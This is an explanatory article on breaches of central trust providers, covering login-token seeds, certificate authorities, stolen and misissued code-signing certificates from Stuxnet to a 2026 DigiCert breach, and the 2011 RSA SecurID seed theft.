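# Breaches of central trust providers, from RSA SecurID and DigiNotar to 2026

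## What trust providers hold and how it can be abused

A trust provider is a firm whose keys, certificates or login services many other organizations rely on for security. Some make the devices that display login codes. Others vouch for the identity of websites, sign software, run the sign-in pages of other companies or store their customers' passwords. Each guards a small secret, either a number or a file of numbers, and whoever gets control of it can often impersonate an employee, a bank's website or a software maker. Since 2010 intruders have repeatedly gone after these secrets instead of attacking the organizations that depend on them one at a time. The best-known early targets were the seeds of RSA's SecurID login tokens and the certificate systems of the Dutch firm DigiNotar, both in 2011.

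How much a thief gains depends on the kind of secret, and the kinds work quite differently.

### Seeds

A login token is a small device, or a phone app, that shows a fresh code every half minute or so. An employee types the code next to a password, as evidence of having the token at hand. The code comes from the time and from a secret number inside the token, the seed. In the openly published method that M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues set out in *TOTP* (2011), the calculation is

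$$T = \lfloor (t - T_0)/X \rfloor, \qquad \text{code} = \text{Truncate}(\text{HMAC}(K, T))$$

Here K is the seed, t the current time in seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ the starting point (normally zero) and X the length of a step, for which M'Raihi and colleagues recommend 30 seconds. With these values, T goes from 1 at second 59 to 2 at second 60, and the code changes. The function HMAC mixes a key with a message. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can predict that output without K. Truncate shortens the result to a code that is easy to type, often six digits.

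The server receives only the code that the employee types. To check it, the server runs the same calculation as the token, so it has to hold the same seed. NIST, the US government's standards institute, acknowledges this in its current rules for login codes and requires strict limits on which software may read the server's copy. A manufacturer that loads the seeds at the factory may also keep a copy. Anyone who copies the seeds can compute valid codes on a laptop for as long as the tokens stay in service, and a code doesn't show which machine computed it.

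NIST caps consecutive wrong attempts at 100, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code about one chance in 10,000. This limit doesn't stop a thief who has the seed, because they need only one attempt. The thief still has to know which employee the seed belongs to, and the password if the login requires one.

### Private keys and certificates

A seed has to exist in at least two places. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using a private key, which the owner keeps, and a matching public key, which the owner can give to anyone. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them, so a thief can't forge signatures with a stolen list of public keys.

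A public key does not identify its owner. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a certificate as a statement that binds a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser relies on a root store, a list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a short chain of certificates. The site presents its certificate. The key that signed it has its own certificate, called an intermediate certificate, through which a root authority authorizes that key to issue certificates on the authority's behalf. The page loads without a warning if the root is in the trust store, every signature is valid, and the site proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate.

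Browser makers decide which certificate authorities are on the list. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), an authority must show why it deserves continued trust, and Google can remove it. The policy also covers intermediates whose private keys are held by an organization other than the one on the list, so more firms can vouch for websites than are on the list.

As a rule, any authority on the list can vouch for any site. An intruder inside one small CA may therefore obtain a rogue certificate for a bank that has never dealt with that CA. A rogue certificate is validly signed but issued without the consent of the party it names. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an impersonator also needs the matching private key, victims whose software trusts the issuing CA, and a way to intercept their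 traffic. Someone in a café might be able to intercept the traffic of people in the same room, while a government or telephone company could do it across a country.

An authority usually deals with a bad certificate by revoking it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires, for instance on a signed list that browsers can consult. This can handle a few bad certificates if browsers check the list. It fails when an intruder has the authority's own key, because the intruder can then create fraudulent revocation lists as well as fraudulent certificates, as Barker and Barker note in *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a NIST draft. The remaining remedy is distrust, which means removing the whole authority from the root store. Every honest website that bought its certificate from that authority then has to find another supplier.

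### Signatures on software and on sign-ins

Software makers use the same mathematics to sign each release with a private key. A code-signing certificate lets the operating system attribute the program to a named publisher. An intruder with the key can make malware look like the publisher's own work.

Cleaning up after a key theft is difficult because signed files stay on people's machines for years. If the CA revokes the certificate, legitimate releases may stop working along with the malicious ones. Barker and Barker suggest that evidence of when a message was signed can partly solve this problem. A receiver who has kept a signed message since day 1 can still trust it after learning that a thief got the key on day 15, and a cryptographic timestamp may protect older signatures in the same way. Both methods require knowing when the key was stolen.

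Sign-in services also rely on signatures. An employee logs in once, at the company's identity provider, which checks the password and the code, then uses its token-signing key to sign a short statement of who has logged in. Engineers call this statement a token too, though it has nothing to do with the device that shows codes. The email and payroll systems check the signature and let the employee in. In the arrangement that NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* describes, they do not check the employee's password or code themselves.

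An intruder who steals the token-signing key can forge a token for any user, including an administrator, without needing a password. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST explains that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the forged tokens look legitimate. Often the best clue is a token used at one service, such as a payroll system, with no matching login at the identity provider.

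### Vaults

Unlike the other trust providers, a password manager company need not hold any usable secret. It stores each customer's vault, an encrypted file of that customer's secrets, but only the customer has the master password. The customer's device derives the encryption key from that password using a deliberately slow function, so each guess takes an attacker some computing time.

Someone who copies the encrypted vaults can keep guessing master passwords indefinitely, because no server limits wrong attempts on a stolen file. If the thief can test 100,000 guesses a second, finding a master password chosen at random from ten billion possibilities takes about 14 hours on average, while finding one made of twelve random letters and digits would take some 500 million years. One theft therefore harms customers very unequally. Changing the master password afterwards doesn't protect the stolen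 copy, so customers have to change the passwords stored in the vault.

### Copying a key and using it in place

A trust provider must keep its signing keys available for use, sometimes all day. The standard protection is a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a private key to sign documents sent by a program and returns the signatures. The HSM does not release the key in readable form, though many models export keys in encrypted form for backup.

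The main limitation of hardware security modules (HSMs) is that they mainly prevent keys from being stolen, not misused. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* explains that a program needs a credential to request signatures from an HSM, and this credential is often stored in an ordinary file on the same machine. Anyone who steals it can also request signatures, even from a different computer if the network allows it, and the HSM's records usually lack the detail needed to expose the misuse. Möller (2025), writing as a developer of software for such devices, reaches the same conclusion in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, which notes that an intruder who controls the computer an HSM is attached to can sign anything. Some HSMs can run extra code that, for example, requires a second approver or limits the rate of signing, but in the usual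 setup the device signs whatever an authorized program submits.

A hypothetical firm, Alder, signs updates for 4,000 software makers. It keeps their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but an old backup disk still holds 300 of them in readable form. An intruder who copies that disk can sign malware at home, even a year later, and Alder's records won't show it because its machines aren't involved. Locking her out of the network won't stop her, so Alder has to replace all 300 keys.

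Another intruder steals the credential of the server that submits updates and uses it over a weekend to have the HSM sign forty malicious programs, while the keys stay inside the HSM. He loses access when Alder changes the credential, and an adequate HSM log would include the forty unauthorized requests.

Using a key in place is often less harmful than copying it, but the harm depends on what the intruder gets signed. A sign-in token typically expires within hours, while a signature on a program can last for years. If an intruder gets a CA's systems to sign an intermediate certificate for his own key, a few minutes of access let him issue certificates long afterward, without copying any of the CA's keys. Even if Alder is convinced that no key left the HSM, its customers can safely go on using those keys only if Alder can prove it.

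### Why firms delegate custody

Protecting keys well is expensive. According to Unmitigated Risk, a large online service needs clusters of HSMs in every region and data-center staff to tend devices designed for manual handling. Some customers share one HSM compartment among many programs or go without HSMs. A specialist or cloud company can spread the cost of equipment and expertise over thousands of clients. Another Unmitigated Risk post argues that this arrangement can be better, with finer access control and automatic backups for disaster recovery. But it questions whether a provider has invested enough to stop someone from using the key to a $100 million Bitcoin wallet.

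Certificate authorities exist for a reason other than money. However good its security, a bank cannot vouch for itself to a browser that has no prior dealings with it, so both need a party that each already trusts. The same goes for logins across organizations. If 1,000 services each assessed 50 identity providers, they would make 50,000 separate decisions, whereas one shared authority would need only 1,050 enrolments. But everyone then depends on a firm whose operations they cannot inspect themselves, which is why Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) ties trust in certificate authorities to whether auditors and the wider community can understand how those authorities run their systems.

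Delegation also conflicts with a basic rule of key management. Barker and Barker advise designing systems so that losing a single key exposes as little data as possible, for example by giving each person a separate key. A trust provider can follow that advice by using a different key for every customer and still keep all the keys in one building. An authority's root key cannot be divided this way, because every certificate beneath it depends on that one key.

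Pooling keys with one provider is not clearly worse than having each firm hold its own. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing their keys to an intruder. On average, 20 firms lose them each year. If all 1,000 move to a provider with a 0.5 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes every firm, the average falls to five firms a year, but all 1,000 lose their keys at once, about once every 200 years. These numbers are made up, and the 0.5 percent is the least certain because a store of 1,000 firms' keys attracts intruders who would not have bothered with most of those firms individually.

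### Four points of comparison

A theft of seeds and a forged website certificate have little in common on the surface. Four questions make such cases comparable.

- What did the provider hold? The answer sets the limit of the damage: codes for particular tokens, certificates for any website, or vaults that still need cracking.
- How did the intruder use it? This covers whether the secret left the building or did its work in place, and against whom.
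- Who noticed? It may have been the provider, a customer or an outsider, and the delay counts as much as the name. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst form, and it is easy to see why, since everyone goes on relying on the key in the meantime.
- What did it take to replace what was lost? Sometimes a new credential is enough. After the loss of a root key, everyone who uses the system has to install a new root certificate, which according to Barker and Barker typically involves expensive physical procedures. Their recovery plan also calls for an inventory of every key and its location, and a provider without one cannot tell its customers which keys to replace.

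## Stolen code-signing certificates since Stuxnet

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found a worm while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The worm installed two Windows drivers, which run with more privileges than ordinary software. Windows loaded them without a warning because each had a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. Analysts named the worm Stuxnet and later determined that it was designed to wreck centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In mid-July VeriSign, the CA that had issued Realtek's code-signing certificate, revoked it. Within days the antivirus firm ESET found a related driver with a valid signature from JMicron, another Taiwanese chip maker.

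*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) describes the keys as stolen from Realtek and JMicron. That is the usual view, though nobody has shown publicly how the thieves did it. Both firms had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so some people suspect a physical break-in, but malware could also have stolen them. Each key could sign programs only in its owner's name, which was enough for Stuxnet. Its Realtek signatures dated from January 2010, so they had passed as valid for about five months before an outsider noticed anything.

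### What Windows checks in a signature

Microsoft's signing standard for Windows programs is called Authenticode. When Windows verifies a signed file, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and compares it with the hash in the signature.
2. It uses the public key in the attached certificate to check that the matching private key produced the signature.
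3. It follows the chain to a root in the Windows root store, as a browser does for a website, and checks that the certificate permits code signing.
4. It checks the dates. The certificate must be valid now, or a trusted timestamp must show that it was valid when the publisher signed.
5. It may look up whether the CA has revoked the certificate. Not every part of Windows does this.

A thief with Realtek's key passes the first three steps just as Realtek does. The signature depends on the file and the key, and it doesn't show who signed the file or where. A thief who signs before the certificate expires passes the date check. Only revocation can separate his programs from Realtek's, and a CA can't revoke the certificate until somebody has noticed the theft.

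Other software has treated a valid signature as a good sign, though signatures were never meant to prove that a program is harmless. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017) point out in *Certified Malware* that antivirus programs often skip signed files. SmartScreen, the Windows reputation system, warns users about downloaded programs that it doesn't recognize. According to Kozák and colleagues, a valid signature alone doesn't prevent the warning if the certificate is new to SmartScreen. One criminal seller told customers that a new certificate needed some 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless files before the warnings stopped. Someone who steals an established publisher's key can use the reputation that the publisher has already built.

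### Copied keys and misused signing systems

The best-known thefts after Stuxnet differ in whether the intruder took the key away or got the victim's own system to sign.

In 2012, an intruder got malware signed with Adobe's key even though the key was stored in a hardware security module (HSM). The intruder took over a build server (a machine that turns source code into finished programs) that was allowed to submit files for signing, and submitted malicious tools, including one that extracted Windows password hashes. Adobe learned of this in September, when it received samples of the tools, and found no evidence that the key had left the HSM. It then had to replace the certificate and re-sign recent releases of its products.

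Bit9 sold software that let a company's computers run only approved programs, and the software treated Bit9's own signature as approval. In February 2013, Bit9 disclosed that intruders had used one of its certificates to sign 32 malicious files, which its software therefore allowed to run, and had then attacked three of its customers. The intruders had entered through a web server in July 2012 and reached a virtual machine from which they could sign files. Bit9 hadn't installed its product on some of its own computers. It described the intruders as having "temporary access" to the certificate, which suggests that they signed the files on Bit9's machine without copying the key, although someone who controls an ordinary machine can usually copy any key stored on it.

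In the ASUS case, which the security firm Kaspersky named ShadowHammer and made public in March 2019, the intruders also appear to have used the signing key on the company's own system without stealing it. Between June and November 2018, they distributed a doctored version of the laptop maker's update tool from ASUS's own servers, with valid ASUS signatures. Kaspersky counted about 57,000 installations among its own users and guessed at more than a million overall, but the malware went beyond its first stage only on some 600 preselected machines. The intruders had modified an ASUS program from 2015 instead of a current one, from which Kaspersky's researchers inferred that the intruders could reach the signing system but not the servers where ASUS built new versions. ASUS never published an account detailed enough to settle the question. In the SolarWinds Orion attack of 2020, the intruders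 needed neither the key nor the signing system, because they altered the program before SolarWinds signed it.

At Nvidia, by contrast, the intruders clearly copied the keys. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole a large quantity of Nvidia's files and began publishing them, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Within days researchers were finding hacking tools that people unconnected with the break-in had signed with the Nvidia certificates. Both certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them. To keep old hardware working, Microsoft exempts drivers from its newer rules if their certificates were issued before the end of July 2015. That left administrators to block the two certificates on their own machines, at the risk of blocking genuine old Nvidia drivers as well.

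### Why revocation works badly for signed code

Programs often stay in use after the certificates behind their signatures expire. Without a timestamp, those signatures would then stop passing the checks. Publishers therefore send each signature to a time-stamping authority, which signs a statement of when it received the signature. Windows still accepts the program after the certificate expires because the timestamp shows that the publisher signed it before then.

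A thief can also timestamp signatures made with a stolen certificate. Stuxnet's makers did this, so the signatures on the worm's drivers stayed valid after Realtek's certificate expired on 12 June 2010, just before VirusBlokAda reported the worm.

When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it has to choose a revocation date. Windows rejects programs with a timestamp after that date and keeps accepting programs with an earlier one. Suppose a publisher releases a program on 1 March, a thief signs malware with the same key on 10 May, and the publisher finds out on 1 August. If the CA enters 1 August, Windows still accepts the malware. If it enters the day it issued the certificate, Windows rejects both the malware and the legitimate program from March. The right date is 10 May, or a little before, but the CA has to know when the thief first used the key to choose it. If somebody later finds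 a malicious file from April, the CA has to move the date back, and Windows then rejects more legitimate releases.

Adobe had the certificate revoked for everything signed after 10 July 2012, so older Adobe programs kept working. It could choose that date with some confidence because the misuse had gone through its own signing service. As far as anyone knows, Realtek had no records of the misuse to consult if the thieves signed on their own computer.

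CAs often set the wrong revocation date for compromised certificates. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found revocation dates that left signed malware valid, as well as revocations that never reached users' computers. In the accompanying talk, the team said that CAs had not revoked two thirds of the compromised certificates found in its earlier work.

### How much malware is signed, and with whose certificates

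Individual cases such as Stuxnet and Nvidia could lead readers to overestimate how common such thefts are. *Certified Malware*, an early attempt at a count, found 325 signed samples in a 2014 data set of more than 150,000 malware samples, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. That is about one in 460. Only 189 of the 325 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The other 136 had malformed signatures, which are typically genuine signatures copied onto a different file. These fail the hash comparison in the first step above.

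So signed malware was rare in that sample. According to Kozák and colleagues' summary of the study, between 2003 and 2014 most certificates on signed malware had been issued to legitimate publishers, from whom criminals later stole the keys.

Between April and November 2017, Kozák and colleagues collected 2.1 million suspicious files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines. They could confidently classify 188,421 of the files as malware. Of these, 14,221 (7.5 percent) had valid signatures, made with 1,163 certificates, compared with about 0.1 percent of the malware in the 2014 data. The two collections differ too much for this comparison to measure growth, but the later one is large enough to show where the certificates came from.

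Kozák and colleagues measured how soon criminals used each certificate after it was issued. If thieves were taking keys from publishers, the thefts should happen at any point in a certificate's life, so about 8 percent of one-year certificates should turn up on malware in their first month, and a smaller share of longer-lived ones. Timestamps allowed the researchers to date the first known misuse of 603 certificates. Around 45 percent of these had signed malware within a month of issue, and around 55 percent within two. The researchers explain this by proposing that criminals had obtained most of the certificates from CAs in order to sign malware, rather than stealing them from honest publishers.

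The argument is indirect. It covers only certificates with timestamped malware, and a thief with lasting access to a publisher could also take each new key as it arrives. But the same researchers had also been monitoring the black market, where they found four main sellers on criminal forums, all of whom claimed that their certificates were newly issued by CAs. An ordinary certificate generally cost between $350 and $500. Two of the sellers asked between $1,600 and $3,000 for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which requires a stricter identity check. One seller opened an online shop. The researchers checked its displayed stock every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41 sales worth $16,150. The sellers weren't worried about revocation, which they told buyers usually "takes ages".

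The researchers then looked for the shop's certificates on malware. The shop's owner said that all his certificates were in the names of British companies, and he listed which CA had issued each one. Among the certificates on malware, the researchers found five that Thawte, one of the two CAs whose certificates he sold, had issued to British companies during those 104 days. New Thawte certificates had appeared in the shop on only nine days, and all five were issued on those days. If the issue dates were independent of one another, this would happen by chance about once in 200,000 times.

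The five companies were all young, and some had existed for only about a month before they got their certificates. None seemed to be mainly in the software business. Kozák and colleagues suspected that they were either shell companies set up to pass the CA's identity check or real small firms that the seller impersonated with details from the public register, but couldn't tell which. Either way, the applications formally met the CA's requirements, because the companies existed and the documents matched.

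The trade has continued. In *Reading the certificate leaves* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, tracks the Chinese cybercrime group GoldenEyeDog through the certificates on its malware, and counts 115 certificates on 2,616 files since 2024. In some cases a reseller had used the same company documents to get certificates from several CAs, so when one CA revoked its certificate, the others stayed valid. Resellers promise each buyer exclusive use but don't always deliver it. According to Walton, a gang of cryptocurrency thieves used one certificate in April 2024, within about two weeks of its issue, and GoldenEyeDog used it almost a year later, two days before it expired. (His tables list the later file under two company names, so one of the entries must be wrong.) Some of the company names on GoldenEyeDog's certificates also appear on malware from Russian criminal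 circles, which suggests a supplier with customers in both countries.

### The hardware rule of 2023

Certificate authorities and the makers of browsers and operating systems agree on common rules through the CA/Browser Forum. Since 1 June 2023, those rules have required every buyer of a publicly trusted code-signing certificate to generate and keep the private key in certified hardware. The key can be held on a USB token, in the buyer's own hardware security module (HSM) or by a signing service that runs one. EV certificates already had this requirement, but buyers of ordinary certificates could keep the key in a file, and many of those files were on developers' laptops and build servers.

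The rule addresses the kind of theft Nvidia suffered. For certificates issued since the rule took effect, an intruder who copies a company's disks no longer finds a working key among the files. The rule does much less to prevent attacks like the one on Adobe, which already had an HSM, because the intruder used it to sign files.

The rule also does not stop criminals who apply for certificates themselves. They receive the certificate and a token that protects its key, as any other customer would. The sellers of 2017 were already mailing EV certificates to their customers on USB tokens. Criminals were therefore already moving from stealing keys to obtaining new certificates six years before the rule, and the rule made stealing keys even less attractive.

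When publishers kept their signing keys in files, attackers had thousands of separate places to steal from, and each theft let them sign as one company. Now that the keys are in hardware, the more attractive target is the process by which a CA decides who gets a certificate, and a handful of CAs make that decision for all publishers. (A CA's own intermediates are more valuable still, and the eMudhra failure of 2026, covered in a later section, involved two for code signing.) GoldenEyeDog normally approached the issuing process through resellers, but in April 2026 part of the group broke into a CA.

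### The DigiCert breach of April 2026

DigiCert is one of the largest certificate authorities. According to its final incident report, which the podcast Security Now! quotes at length, a supposed customer opened a support chat on 2 April and sent a ZIP file that was meant to contain a screenshot. The file contained a program in the Windows screensaver format, which runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's machine. DigiCert found the infection the next day, cleaned the machine and concluded that it had contained the attack. On 4 April the same method infected another analyst's machine, which lacked the CrowdStrike sensor that should have raised the alarm. DigiCert had not checked whether all the machines exposed to the attack had the sensor. It couldn't establish why this machine lacked one, because it keeps the relevant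 logs for only three years and the machine was older than that.

The infected machine gave the intruder access to an internal support portal, where analysts could view a customer's account as the customer sees it. Analysts couldn't place orders or manage users in this view, but they could see the initialization codes for EV code-signing certificates that DigiCert had approved and customers hadn't yet collected.

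When a customer orders such a certificate, DigiCert verifies the customer's identity, approves the order and sends an initialization code. The customer enters the code into DigiCert's installer, which generates a key pair on a hardware token and sends the public key to DigiCert. DigiCert then issues the certificate for that key. At this last stage, its system checked only that the order was approved and that the code belonged to it, and did not check again who was using the code. With codes from the portal, the intruder could therefore run the installer himself and receive certificates in the customers' names for keys that he controlled.

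The intruder used DigiCert's issuing system to get certificates for private keys he had controlled from the start. He stole no private keys from customers and no signing keys from DigiCert, so the requirement to keep private keys in hardware made no difference. The certificates would keep working after DigiCert had locked him out.

He also got certificates in better-known names than buyers on the black market, who mostly get the name of an obscure firm. Researchers found malware signed with new EV certificates in the names of Lenovo, Kingston and Palit Microsystems, all established hardware makers. Each name had passed a genuine identity check carried out for the real customer. The timing test of Kozák and colleagues would class these certificates as issued for abuse because they were used to sign malware soon after issue, but the companies named on them were real and had done nothing wrong.

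DigiCert discovered this with outside help. Walton (2026) explains in *Introducing CylindricalCanine* that Expel had tracked this malware for years and knew which certificates usually came with it. That pattern changed in April, when the group, a part of GoldenEyeDog that he calls CylindricalCanine, began using DigiCert certificates, some in the names of companies that had previously held valid ones. Expel reported this to DigiCert. The malware was a remote-control program from the same family the group had used on the support analysts.

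Outside reports began arriving on 5 April, the day after the second infection. DigiCert receives such reports regularly and at first treated these as ordinary misuse (NewMaxx, 2026, *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)*). It did not reopen the investigation and find the other infected machine until 14 April. By 17 April it had revoked 60 certificates. It could tie 27 of them to the intruder, 11 through outside reports and 16 through its own investigation. This split understates the outsiders' share, because DigiCert looked for the 16 only after outsiders had alerted it to the problem. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, the company itself called a security researcher's report a piece of luck.

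DigiCert revoked the remaining 33 certificates as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. It says it revoked every certificate within 24 hours of discovery. That period began when DigiCert identified a certificate as suspect, not when the intruder collected it, so some could have been used to sign malware for a week or more.

DigiCert set the revocation date of all 60 certificates to the day each was issued. That would have been drastic for a stolen key, but it did little harm for the 27, because the rightful customers had never received those certificates and had signed nothing with them. The effect on the other 33 is less clear. If a customer had collected one and released a program signed with it, that program lost its valid signature wherever Windows checks for revocation, even if the signature was timestamped. DigiCert also cancelled the pending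 orders, so those customers had to apply again.

On 14 and 15 April, according to the text in Security Now!, DigiCert changed the support portal so that analysts no longer saw the codes. The flaw had survived because DigiCert had classified the codes as workflow data, although anyone who held one could use it to collect a certificate, and had defined privileged access as direct access to the CA's own systems, which excluded the portal. Strict controls therefore applied to the people near the signing keys but not to support staff, whose job includes opening files from strangers. The analysts' login did not stop the intruder either, because it treated the analyst's own computer as proof of identity and the intruder was working from that computer.

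On 30 April Microsoft updated its Defender antivirus program to catch malware signed with the misissued certificates. The update also wrongly flagged two of DigiCert's root certificates as malware, and on some computers Defender removed them from the Windows root store. Those computers immediately stopped trusting every program whose signature depended on the two roots, whoever had made it, which showed what the heavier remedy of distrust would have meant. Some users thought they had a serious infection and reinstalled Windows. Microsoft soon corrected the error and restored the roots, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, assured DigiCert's customers that they only needed to keep Defender up to date.

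## The theft of the RSA SecurID seeds in 2011

In March 2011 intruders went after the secret seeds of SecurID, a login token from RSA, the security division of the American storage company EMC. Thousands of organizations relied on these seeds, whereas a thief with Realtek's key could sign programs only as Realtek. Banks, government agencies and arms manufacturers used the tokens to check who was connecting to their networks, and about 40 million were in use.

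RSA said little in public about what the intruders took, and ten-year nondisclosure agreements kept many of its executives quiet. The fullest account is WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (2021), for which Andy Greenberg interviewed several of them after the agreements expired. It relies heavily on memory, and the people he interviewed disagree about how much the thieves could do with the data.

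### How a SecurID login works

A SecurID token is a small fob whose six-digit code typically changes every 60 seconds. Each token leaves the factory with its own 128-bit seed. A set of class slides, Boston University's *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, gives the calculation as

$$\text{code} = H(\text{seed}, \text{time}, \text{serial number})$$

H is a function built on AES, a standard cipher. The serial number is not secret, since it appears on the back of the token. The customer's server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. It usually does so for the neighbouring minutes as well, because the clocks in cheap tokens drift.

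The employee also types a PIN, so neither a lost token nor an observed PIN is enough on its own to log in. Users choose their own PINs and the customer's server checks them, so RSA holds no copy. Once a thief has the seed, only the PIN protects the login. If the PIN has four digits and the server locks the account after ten wrong attempts, a thief who guesses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. If he has malware on the employee's computer, he can record the PIN instead.

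RSA originally kept the algorithm secret too. In December 2000 somebody posted working code for the older version on a public mailing list, and the newer tokens use a published cipher, so the seed is the only thing an outsider lacks. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Nobody attacks SecurID that way, because it is far easier to copy the seeds from someone who has kept them.

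### From a spreadsheet to the seed store

On 3 March 2011 an e-mail with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan" went to one EMC employee, with copies to three others. It seemed to come from the recruiting website Beyond.com, and its only text was a one-line request to open the attached spreadsheet. Mikko Hypponen (2011) explains in *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA* how Timo Hirvonen, his colleague at the Finnish security firm F-Secure, found the message five months later among tens of millions of malware samples. Someone, most likely at RSA or EMC, had uploaded it to VirusTotal on 19 March.

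The four addressees match the account that Uri Rivner, an RSA executive, gave at a panel that June. He said that four employees had received the e-mails in their Junk folders and that one of them had opened the file anyway (Rashid, 2011, *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*). In April, RSA had described two different e-mails sent to two small groups (Dark Reading, *RSA SecureID Attack Began With Excel File Rigged With Flash Zero-Day*), so F-Secure may have found only one of the two.

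The spreadsheet contained a Flash object, which Excel ran automatically. The object exploited a flaw that Adobe, the maker of Flash, had not yet patched, and it installed Poison Ivy, a common remote-control program. As Mikko Hypponen concluded, RSA couldn't have protected itself by patching, but Hirvonen told WIRED that the exploit would have failed on a newer version of Windows or Office, or if the employee had lacked the right to install programs.

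Sam Curry, a senior RSA executive at the time of the theft, describes a different start to the attack in Malicious Life's *RSA Breach*, a podcast produced with the security firm Cybereason, his employer by then. He says the intruders first hacked a recruiting partner of RSA and exploited the spreadsheets the two firms were already exchanging. The e-mail that F-Secure found has a forged sender and doesn't support his version, although the intruders could have learned whom to write to from an earlier break-in at a partner.

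The first infected PC belonged to an employee in Australia. Windows keeps the credentials of logged-in users in memory, and the intruders had a tool that could read them. They used these credentials to log in to other machines and read the memory of those too, until they had administrators' passwords and reached a server that held hundreds of users' credentials. The method is routine today, but it surprised RSA's analysts in 2011.

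On 8 March a systems administrator noticed that a user had logged in to a server from a PC he didn't normally use, and that the permissions on his account looked odd. Colleagues asked Bill Duane, a veteran engineer, for his opinion, and he thought the administrator was crazy. The administrator insisted, and analysts found suspicious logins going back several days.

RSA discovered the break-in itself, five days after the e-mail arrived, which was unusual. In *Written Testimony* to the House intelligence committee, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello (2011), cited a Verizon study in which an outsider had alerted the victim in 86 percent of breaches. The comparison was fair, but early discovery helps only if the defenders know which machines to protect first, and the intruders were still able to reach the seeds after 8 March.

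Accounts differ on what the analysts did in those days. Duane remembers shutting down systems within a minute or two of seeing the intruders in them. Curry says the analysts left the intruders in the network to study them. He describes a group of about eight, apparently in China, who worked regular hours and took predictable lunch breaks. RSA planned to throw them out on 15 March but then discovered a second, much more skilled group that had hacked the first. If he is right, RSA may have been watching the weaker group while the other went after the seeds. The NSA's director later blamed China for the intrusion.

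Todd Leetham, one of the analysts, found the theft in the network logs. The intruders had spent nine hours copying seeds to a server they had hacked at the hosting company Rackspace. The logs included the server's username and password. Leetham logged in, probably in violation of US hacking law, and saw the whole collection in one compressed file. He typed the command to delete it, but the server returned "File not found." The intruders had moved the file seconds earlier. Even if he had deleted it, he could not have known whether they had another copy.

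IT Pro's 2011 article *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw* supports part of this story, relaying RSA's statement that the stolen files went to an external machine at a hosting provider. The dates are less certain. Leetham puts his attempt three or four days into the hunt, which would be 11 or 12 March, but in WIRED's sequence of events the security team learned of the theft late on 15 March. In Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 116*, Curry says RSA needed nearly three days to be sure of what had left the network, which may explain the discrepancy.

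### The air gap and the retained seeds

RSA kept the seeds on a server it called the seed warehouse. Executives told WIRED that an air gap protected the part of the network where RSA made the tokens, meaning that no computer there was connected to any machine on the internet. But Leetham says the warehouse was connected to a server on RSA's ordinary network, which fetched a batch of seeds every 15 minutes through a firewall that blocked every other machine. RSA then encrypted the batch and wrote it to a CD for the customer, who loaded it onto the server that checked the codes.

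The firewall restricted which machine could request seeds, but apparently nothing limited how many it could request. The server would normally have connected 36 times in nine hours. During the theft, three hacked servers sent their requests through it, and Leetham saw thousands of requests a second. That rate is roughly enough to copy all 40 million seeds in nine hours, which would take about 1,200 a second. At 16 bytes each, the seeds take up only 640 megabytes, so the volume of traffic leaving the network might not have looked alarming. But if the warehouse had enforced a limit of 10,000 seeds every 15 minutes, the intruders could have taken at most 360,000 over nine hours, less than 1 percent of the total.

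RSA also put more seeds at risk by keeping them after delivery. The link existed to supply customers with the seeds of new tokens. If a token lasted four years on average, RSA was making about 10 million tokens a year, and the warehouse would have held around 800,000 seeds at a time if RSA had emptied it every month. Because RSA kept old seeds as backups, the link led to the seeds of tokens that people had been carrying for years.

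Bruce Schneier's security blog post *Details of the RSA Hack* (2011) relayed F-Secure's findings, and readers argued in the comments about why RSA had kept copies of the seeds. Several saw no reason to keep them, and one said RSA should have written the seeds once to a CD, sent it with the tokens and kept nothing.

Others replied that customers lose their seeds. Suppose a bank with 50,000 tokens wipes its login server by mistake and can't find the CD that holds the seeds. If RSA has a copy, the bank can be running again within a day. If not, the tokens are useless, because nobody can load a new seed into a sealed token. The bank has to buy 50,000 new ones and mail them out, and one reader thought a vendor who told a customer to do that would lose the customer. Mark Currie added that customers of such systems often have small budgets and high staff turnover and are bad at backups. The vendor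 keeps copies to protect its own reputation, and after years of sales those copies are a very valuable target.

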